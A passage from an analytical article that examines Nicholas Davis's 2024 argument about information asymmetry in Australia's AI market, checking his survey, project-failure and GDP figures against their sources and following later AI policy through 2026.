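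Both points can be true. A right to challenge an automated decision would have helped the recipients whatever software the government used, which is a reason to put that right in general law. Robodebt fits Davis's account of a failing market less well, because the government ran the scheme itself and the people who could not see how it worked were not customers.

### The figures in the article

Davis supported his argument with three sets of figures, and none of them measures information asymmetry directly.

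Davis cited the National AI Centre's Responsible AI Index, which found that 78% of organisations believed they were developing and deploying AI responsibly, but only 29% were applying practices to that end. Maddocks, a law firm, describes the 78% as the share who agreed with statements about ethical AI performance. The gap is unsurprising, because agreeing with a survey statement commits an organisation to very little. Maddocks attributes both figures to the 2025 index, but Davis quoted them in 2024, so they must be at least that old. The figures suggest that many organisations overrate their own conduct, but they don't show that suppliers deceive customers.

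Davis cited only unnamed "estimates" for his claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail. In Scimex's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025), Mary-Anne Williams of the University of New South Wales says that over 80% of all innovations worldwide fail to deliver their expected value, and she thinks AI is no different. She does not name a source either. If she is right, Davis's figure mostly reflects how hard it is to innovate and is weak evidence of a problem specific to the AI market.

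Davis's largest number was an economic gain of up to A$600 billion a year by 2030, which he said would lift Australia's GDP to 25% above its 2023 level. He attributed the figure to estimates the government had used. In the standard, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives a range of $170 billion to $600 billion and cites a report on automation that the consultancy McKinsey published in March 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. Davis's "up to" was accurate, but he left out the lower end, which by the same arithmetic would lift GDP by about 7%. In its announcement that day, the government quoted a Tech Council estimate of $45 billion to $115 billion a year for generative AI alone.

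### The AI Expert Group and later policy

Davis's article discusses the published documents but does not mention the AI Expert Group. In HTI's statement the same day, he spoke about the standard. Santow, who was a member of the group, spoke about the proposals paper and called for legislation by 2025 at the latest. Neither described how the group worked or what it advised.

When the government dropped the mandatory proposals in December 2025, Scimex collected comments from more than thirty academics. They included a Professor Davis who thought the new plan was weakest on risk, but this was Joseph Davis, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, not Nicholas Davis. Nicholas Davis and Santow discussed gaps in AI regulation and who should answer for failures in an interview for Minderoo, a philanthropic foundation. Minderoo gives no date for the interview and does not mention the dropped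 proposals or the frontier duties announced in November 2026 in its summary.

His 2024 reasoning would support part of those duties. Independent evaluation would produce evidence about the most advanced models that does not depend on the seller's claims. But a business choosing between two chatbots would still need to know how each supplier had adapted the model and tested the finished product, and the company that asked Davis for advice would still have had to find out what its own staff were doing.
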